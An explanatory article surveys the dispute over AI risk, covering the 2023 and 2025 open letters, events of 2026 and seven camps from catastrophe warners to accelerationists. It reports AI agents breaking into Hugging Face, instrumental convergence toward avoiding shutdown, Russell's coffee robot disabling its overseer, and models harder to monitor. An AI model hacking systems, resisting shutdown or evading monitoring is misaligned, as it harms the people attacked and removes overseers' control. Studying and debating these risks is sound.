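# Superintelligence or present harms: why experts keep disagreeing about AI risk, and how the media stage the dispute

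## What the dispute is about and how it became public

The dispute over AI risk is about what harm artificial intelligence (AI) may do, how soon, and which harms governments and companies should deal with first. Computer scientists, company heads, politicians, philosophers and campaigners take part. For years they argued mostly within universities, a few nonprofits and the AI companies. The argument reached a general audience in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. By September 2026 a socialist senator and a former adviser to Donald Trump were making speeches about it from the same stage in Washington.

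People use "AI risk" for at least three questions: whether AI could end humanity or leave people alive but without power over their own affairs, whether it will remove most jobs, and what damage it is doing now. An answer to one settles little about the others. An economist may expect mass unemployment, lasting and far worse than in an ordinary recession, and still think extinction is a fantasy. Someone who studies biased hiring software may find both forecasts unproven and the software harmful enough to worry about. In public, though, the questions get mixed together, often by a single speaker. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* quotes Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, asking on CNN in December 2025, "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" Nine months later Sanders was warning that AI might escape human control.

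### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single program might qualify if it could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software as well as the people now paid to do those jobs. Definitions vary considerably. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) defines AGI more loosely, as a hypothetical AI that does "many tasks better than humans", which need not mean most tasks.

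Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would also have to outdo the best virologists at virology, the best hackers at hacking, and the best experts in nearly every other profession. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) similarly requires that the system "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

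An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, describes one scenario in which an AI pursues a goal so effectively that it eliminates humanity as collateral damage. Loss of control is a different idea, though the two often appear together. It means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes, and it need not kill anyone. In an example from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) takes over the internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

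Present harms, which some writers call near-term harms, are the damage AI systems already do through biased decisions, surveillance, fraud and false information. A standard example is a job-application system that learns from past data and applies the prejudices in that data to new applicants.

Finally, p(doom), where p stands for probability, is a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Business Today reports two such figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI above 10% within the decade. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, has put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 20%. The two figures are not directly comparable because Hinton's, at least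 as Business Today reports it, has no time limit.

### Two lines of concern

The worry about superintelligence reached the AI industry early, partly through a book. In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a machine much more intelligent than people might help humanity spread into space or, under certain conditions, cause its extinction. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, held a conference with Bostrom at the centre of the discussion. According to Reporter.gr, which draws on the Washington Post, the roughly 80 guests included the co-founders of DeepMind, the laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier, and three people who would later help to found OpenAI. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, has said that the warnings of 2015 did nothing to prevent the technology's rapid development.

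The other line of concern began with systems already in use. Researchers in what journalists now call the "AI ethics" camp studied how AI systems absorb bias from their training data. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, gives facial recognition and the sorting of job applications as typical cases. It also lists mass surveillance, worker exploitation, the environmental impact of data centres and the power of technology companies among the camp's concerns.

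The best-known text on the present-harms side is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to parrots because the models generate text by predicting likely words. Among the problems they discuss is the models' tendency to produce harmful or misleading language. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 in a dispute over the paper, before it appeared.

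### 2023: two letters and a reply

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that cited work from both lines of concern in a single footnote, with the Stochastic Parrots paper first and Bostrom's book second. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange it quickly. AI development in general could continue, and the laboratories were to use the pause to agree on safety protocols that independent outside experts would audit.

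The signatories made their case by asking four questions, which together touch on all three meanings of AI risk. Should people let machines flood their information channels with "propaganda and untruth"? Should they automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation?

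The letter is dated 22 March but became public on Tuesday 28 March. The next morning, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in Fortune, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's count later reached 31,810.

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell answered the letter on 31 March, in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They had proposed some of the letter's measures themselves two years earlier, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those measures, and they traced the hype to longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: worker exploitation and "massive data theft"; the spread of synthetic media, which reproduces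 oppression and pollutes the supply of information; and the concentration of power in few hands.

They wrote that "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and critics of catastrophe talk have repeated the point ever since. This is the distraction claim, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention or resources away from present harms. Mitchell put it more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

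The four wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and answer for what their products put out. They quoted with approval the letter's view that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either. They wanted gig workers, artists and immigrants who live with the effects to have a say.

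Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much shorter text of one sentence. Its signatories hold that reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The text contained no demand for a pause or any other specific measure, and no mention of jobs or propaganda. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the number of signatories at more than 350.

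Who signed the statement mattered more than how many did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The statement itself does not mention present harms, but in the release the center called it "crucial" to address the negative impacts that people around the world already feel.

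There was at least one attempt that year to combine both kinds of concern in one demand. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, issued a joint letter on licensing AI, subtitled "On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". They asked for three specific policies in the United States.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalled that Silicon Valley did not heed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. On 22 October 2025 the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The new statement set no end date and concerned a kind of system that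 nobody had yet built, whereas the 2023 signatories had asked for a six-month pause and named an existing model as the threshold.

Its signatories were also a much stranger mix. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, and so did Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, who had worked in the Trump White House. On the day of release, the news agency AFP counted more than 700 names in SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By the end of the month the Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the total later passed 134,000.

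The preamble again listed several risks together, including "human economic obsolescence", the loss of civil liberties, national security risks and extinction. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) replaced "human economic obsolescence" with "mass unemployment", and SiliconANGLE reported that the signatories wanted to suspend work on AGI. A ban on AGI would cover much more than a ban on superintelligence.

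In March 2026 the institute followed with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose 33 principles include keeping humans in charge of AI and holding AI companies accountable for the effects of their technology.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

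Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left before any of his shares in the company vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Two current employees publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of them, Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

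On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down, because AI systems had begun to speed up the work of building their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee. Anthropic adopted this step immediately and on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

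This was a narrower request than the open letters had made. "Pacing does not mean halting", Amodei wrote, adding that the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense" at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

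His rivals answered within days. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China.

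On Tuesday 15 September, the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom before nearly 300 people. Sanders spoke of AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping human control. He announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports him saying that regulating AI was neither a progressive issue nor a conservative one but "as American as apple pie".

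Bannon took the stage directly after Sanders. "We're not doomers," he said, using the mocking word for people who expect an AI catastrophe, but he also refused to give the technology companies "carte blanche." The two men disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and send home Chinese nationals in American laboratories.

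The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had already ruled out a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States. The AI bill the House was about to vote on that week dealt with household electricity prices near new data centres, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

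## Who holds which position, and on what grounds

Sanders and Bannon could share a stage because both wanted AI development to slow down, but they gave different reasons and wanted different laws. Most alliances in this dispute are like that, so it is more useful to start from the arguments than to sort people into optimists and pessimists. There are roughly seven arguments, and some people hold parts of more than one.

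### Catastrophe is a serious possibility

Hinton, Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all believe that AI companies will probably build systems more intelligent than people, and that nobody has a reliable way to make such systems share human aims. They conclude that governments must act before the systems exist, because afterwards people may be unable to correct a mistake. A September 2026 AFP report carried by The Standard describes Yudkowsky as a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

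Hinton told European leaders in Dublin in November 2026 that being intelligent and sharing human goals are quite different things, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. A very intelligent system could be extremely good at achieving a goal that nobody would want.

The reason to think odd goals could be harmful is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. A system that designs drugs and one that trades shares both do better with more money and computing power. Neither can finish its job if someone switches it off, so each has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

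A toy calculation shows why the claim covers most goals. Suppose a system can bring about ten end states, one of which is its own shutdown, and its goal is chosen at random, so that each end state is equally likely to satisfy the goal best. Shutdown is best in one case out of ten, and in the other nine the system does better by staying on. With *n* end states, staying on is better in (*n* − 1)/*n* of cases. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But training does not pick goals at random, and real systems do not pursue any goal perfectly. The mathematics makes the tendency plausible but does not measure how strong it is in an actual chatbot.

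In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton gives the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, but Hinton thinks it might still take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

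Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disputed the whole idea in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. He argued that humans want to dominate because evolution made them that way, and that a machine would have no such drive unless engineers built it in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, then its best plan for fetching coffee includes doing so. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. This moved the disagreement from whether the incentive exists to whether developers can build safeguards that a much more capable system will not get around.

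Yudkowsky and Soares think they cannot, at least with present methods. The argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look right, without knowing what the numbers mean.
2. Training therefore produces aims that only resemble the intended ones. Evolution rewarded humans for eating energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sweeteners without calories.
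3. A superintelligence with such aims would have other uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and it would win any conflict over them.
4. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The first failure on a stronger system would leave nobody to learn from it.

They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, by treaty, and monitor large collections of AI chips.

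In January 2026 Amodei criticised this line of reasoning for a "hidden assumption", that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He argues that real models pick up a mixture of humanlike traits. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that pessimists argue for this single-mindedness at length and do not just assume it. One reason they give is that companies train systems to succeed at long and difficult tasks, which rewards consistent pursuit of a goal. By September Amodei was describing the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. That is closer to the behaviour he had doubted, though the agents may have had no goal beyond their immediate task.

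Hinton and Bengio do not go as far as the book. Hinton told the Guardian that he is not a pessimist and that AI could bring a wonderful future, though people might have been better off never developing it, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. He expects a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2027, such as a massive power failure or a week without a working financial system, and hopes it will make people pay attention. In Ma's report, he compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and wants independent evaluators to test models much as American regulators test drugs.

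Bengio thinks the danger comes from agency, a system's capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without goals of its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that on 13 October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to record every containment failure and set containment standards for models that can hack.

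### Present harms and concentrated power come first

Gebru and Bender do not expect today's methods to produce superintelligence. They also think attention should go to harms that people can already document, most of which fall on people with little say over the technology. So they want governments to regulate what companies are doing now.

Bender's doubts about superintelligence come from linguistics. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns of their messages well enough to replace one of them in small talk. Then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, so it has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language does not learn what the language is about.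 On this view, fluent text is not evidence of a mind. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further, treating "AI" as a marketing label for several unrelated kinds of automation.

Gebru objects to AGI on engineering grounds. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers test a product against a stated purpose, and that a system meant to do everything has none, so nobody can say what would count as passing. They want developers to give up on AGI and build narrow systems for defined tasks.

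Bender's octopus argument is now the weaker half of the case. A program that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not it understands the word "server", and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. Bender can still reply that the company that gave the program its access is to blame, and that the remedy is ordinary liability. Gebru's argument has held up better. Agents that attack a company without being asked to are a fair example of a product whose makers could not specify in advance what it would do, though Hinton can use the same example to support his own conclusion.

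The worry about concentrated power has spread well beyond this camp. In a manifesto published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg called control by a single entity or government the bigger danger, according to Financial Express. He proposes broad access to AI as the safeguard, whereas Gebru wants regulators to restrain companies like his. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and counts AI companies among those who might abuse it.

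### The normal technology view

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a normal technology, will remain one for the foreseeable future, and should be treated as one. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, whether those who hold it hope for utopia or fear extinction.

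Their prediction depends on dividing technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. They think most of what generative AI has produced so far is invention, and that diffusion takes far longer because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, needed about 40 years to reorganise around the electric motor. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it will be useful.

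Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow diffusion gives people time and choices. A firm decides what to connect an AI system to, and it can use audits, monitoring and cut-off switches, as it does with other dangerous machinery. They also doubt that making models safe will achieve much. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the recipient's spam filter is the better defence. They conclude that governments should make society more resilient. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, which would concentrate power and leave everyone else dependent on those companies' security.

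Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the same month as the essay. In their scenario, an AI company automates its own research, superintelligence follows within months, and one of the two endings is human extinction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared the two visions and announced that they were expanding their own into a book for 2027. They think a compromise is hard to find because the *AI 2027* side assumes that capability drives events, while they assume that deployment does.

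The two groups nevertheless published a list of shared beliefs in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not run critical systems. They still disagreed mainly about whether strong AGI is near.

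The most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company can start using a new model to build the next one the same day, without waiting for law firms to adopt it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this had been the main driver of AI progress since roughly that summer. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong response to their essay, attributes the essay's popularity mostly to people wanting it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that faster invention does not speed up hospitals or courts, and that people can still refuse to hand over control. This answer works well for economic effects but less well for an agent that escapes from a test, because such an agent can do damage without anyone adopting it.

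### Language models are the wrong route

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accept that machines may one day match people, but they hold that building larger language models with more text and computing power will not achieve this. LeCun thinks human-level intelligence requires a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. Marcus thinks it requires explicit rules and facts that a system can apply to cases unlike anything in its training data. If they are right, companies that only enlarge today's models will not reach the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears.

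LeCun supports this with two calculations. The first is that by the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or some 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much as all the text used to train the largest models, and the child has also learned how physical objects behave. The second calculation concerns errors in a model's answer, which it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If every token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would stay correct only 37% of the time. The formula is right, but the assumption that errors are permanent is shaky, because newer models often correct their own mistakes.

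Recent results are awkward for both men. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. On 1 December, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, had thrown the mathematical world into disarray.

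LeCun has long answered such examples by saying that mathematics and code, unlike a kitchen, are made of symbols and obey checkable rules. Marcus points out that today's products use search engines and run conventional programs, which makes them the kind of hybrid he recommended. Both replies defend the theory by narrowing what it covers. If companies can add the missing parts as they go, the limits of pure language models are a poor guide to what those companies will have built in five years.

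The two men also draw different conclusions about risk. In September 2026, The Standard still listed LeCun among those who dismiss warnings of existential danger as overblown. Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter and asked the US Senate that year for a new agency to oversee AI, because he thought unreliable systems were dangerous enough to justify both steps.

### Build faster

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that delaying AI is the risky choice, because AI will bring enormous benefits and people will die for lack of discoveries that slower development postpones. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he adds that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no wishes. He concludes that governments should stay out of the way. His later "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" names existential risk among the enemies of progress, and he has compared AI regulation to Prohibition,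 according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a New York Times overview of the camps.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, stresses competition with China. He wants light federal rules in place of a growing number of state laws. When Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, Sacks criticised the proposal and said the AI laboratories themselves set the technological frontier. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, argues in The Standard that small companies cannot afford to comply with safety rules.

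Jensen Huang became the most prominent voice for this side in the autumn of 2026. He co-founded Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. Financial Express quotes him dismissing predictions of an AI apocalypse as "complete nonsense" and saying there is "zero chance" that AI ends the world by 2030. On Ezra Klein's podcast in September, he criticized Hinton by name, saying that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the estimate of 10 to 20% was "not grounded on science". Constantin reports that Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

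Huang is right that Hinton's figure of 10 to 20% is not based on measurement, but neither is Huang's own figure of zero. The two figures are compatible, since Huang's stops at 2030 and Hinton's covers the coming decades. Andreessen's point that AI has no wishes does little to rule out harm, because Russell's coffee robot has none and still disables the person.

The accelerationists' best argument is the harm done by delay. Amodei feels its force too. In the essay where he asks the industry to slow down, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a late cure still arrives, whereas people could not undo an AI takeover. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton told the Guardian. Accelerationists answer that losing the lead to an authoritarian China might be just as hard to undo. Huang, who sees safety as an engineering problem, concedes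 that a laboratory should not release an AI it does not control, but he does not want governments to do the checking.

### Build, but with limits

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis expect some of the benefits that Andreessen expects and some of the dangers that Hinton fears. They think the size of the danger depends on what developers and governments do, and conclude that companies should go on building, more carefully and under shared rules. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks companies that take these precautions well can shame or tempt their rivals into doing the same, which he calls a race to the top.

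Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* sums up his position as a warning against both "doomerism" and dismissiveness. He considers disaster plausible but not inevitable. In November 2026 he asked for a law with at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing. Landymore reports that Anthropic started by slowing its own work: it put off the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would meanwhile keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the United States does not fall behind while it slows down.

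In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis expects AGI within "a few short years". By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, a more demanding definition than most. He is confident that people can solve the technical risks if they give themselves time, but he thinks the commercial and geopolitical race is taking that time away. He proposes an American standards body modelled on the one that polices stockbrokers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass its tests before anyone could deploy them in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

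Altman wants a different kind of limit. On 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if people no longer understood it. They would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Brockman says this is getting harder because advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports.

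Amodei writes that it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safe AI is possible, or of how Anthropic would discover that it isn't. Zvi adds that a race to the top is still a race, since Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence along with everything else.

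Amodei answers that if careful companies stood aside, less careful ones and authoritarian states would build the technology anyway. Embedded evaluators are meant to help with Zvi's other doubt, because outsiders could notice what the company had missed. But Zvi reports that the laboratories promised evaluators full employee-like access and have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets. For now, the position depends a good deal on trusting the companies' own judgement.

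### Populist opposition

Sanders and Bannon base their position on who makes the decisions about AI. They argue that a handful of very rich companies are remaking work and public life without the consent of the people who will live with the results. They conclude that elected governments should make those decisions instead.

Sanders sees AI as a tool of "oligarchs" that threatens working people. According to Business Standard, besides the ban on superintelligence, he wants to halt the construction of new data centres, hold back advanced AI until the country has a federal agency to regulate it, and impose a one-time 50% tax on the leading AI firms to finance a fund for the public. Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson also worry about lost jobs and the industry's political power and, according to Texas Public Radio, about child safety and threats to traditional social and religious values.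 Bannon wants slower development and a national regulator.

Bannon uses the usual objection about China against those who raise it. "So why are we letting the Chinese Communist Party drive us?" he asked in Washington. His plan to cut China off and Sanders's plan for a treaty each have an obvious weakness, since China can develop its own chips and a treaty needs a way to catch cheats. But neither man has to show that superintelligence is near, because someone who thinks chatbots will never get much cleverer can still object to who owns them.

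### Allies on one question, opponents on another

| Position | How capable, and when? | Can people control it? | Which harms matter most? | What should governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious catastrophe risk (Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Soares) | Beyond human level, possibly within years | Not with today's methods | Loss of control, extinction | Hinton and Bengio: testing and containment rules. Yudkowsky and Soares: a worldwide halt |
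| Present harms first (Gebru, Bender) | No superintelligence from current methods | Only narrow systems with a defined purpose | Bias, surveillance, exploitation, concentrated power | Force disclosure and hold companies liable |
| Normal technology (Narayanan, Kapoor) | Powerful, with effects over decades | Yes, with ordinary safety measures | Accidents, misuse, concentrated power | Build resilience and keep access broad |
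| Wrong route (LeCun, Marcus) | Human level only with new methods | LeCun: yes, by design. Marcus: not reliably today | LeCun: closed, concentrated AI. Marcus: unreliable systems and misuse | LeCun: leave research free. Marcus: create a regulator |
| Build faster (Andreessen, Sacks, Huang) | Very capable soon, with no will of its own | Yes, as an engineering problem | Lost benefits, a Chinese lead | Regulate lightly |
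| Build with limits (Amodei, Altman, Hassabis) | AGI or superintelligence probably within years | Yes, if development is careful enough | Loss of control, misuse, concentrated power | Set common standards and manage the pace |
| Populist opposition (Sanders, Bannon) | Powerful enough to threaten jobs now | Not if companies decide alone | Lost jobs, corporate power, harm to children | Sanders: pause and ban. Bannon: slow down and cut off China |

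The experts group differently from one column to the next. Gebru and Andreessen both think talk of extinction is baseless, but they want opposite laws. Yudkowsky and Altman both think superintelligence could escape human control, but Yudkowsky wants to forbid it and Altman is building it. Sanders would also ban superintelligence, though mostly on behalf of people Yudkowsky hardly mentions in his argument.

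Amodei and Bannon are unlikely allies on China, as both want to keep American chips out of the country. Huang, who sells the chips, has clashed publicly with Amodei over export controls. Hinton sides with neither Amodei nor the accelerationists on China. In a Channel 4 interview that 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports, he rejected the argument that the West must keep building more powerful AI to avoid falling behind China.

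### Who changed position, and why

For most of his career, Hinton thought machines would surpass people only in the distant future. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had once expected it to take 30 to 50 years or more. He changed his mind because chatbots had turned out far more capable than he expected. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains do, because a thousand copies of a program can each learn something different and share it instantly. 24 Chasa reports that until recently he thought loss of control was about ten years off. He now takes seriously that it could come much sooner, after hearing the forecasts of Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who sees a high risk of it within three years.

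Bengio's reasons in 2023 were similar. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he told the US Senate that superhuman systems would probably arrive within 5 to 20 years and that researchers did not yet know how to make them safe. He also wrote that year about how hard it is for a scientist to accept that his life's work may do great harm. Both men had revised their estimates of how soon the dangers of superintelligence would matter. Their arguments for why it would be dangerous were not new, and Yudkowsky had published most of them years before.

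Altman has moved back and forth. In 2023 he signed the extinction statement and proposed that the government license powerful models. By mid-2025 he was describing progress as gradual and manageable, according to Business Standard, and he told the Senate that requiring government approval before each release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September Altman accepted Amodei's call for pacing. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he said the tradeoff was worth making to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

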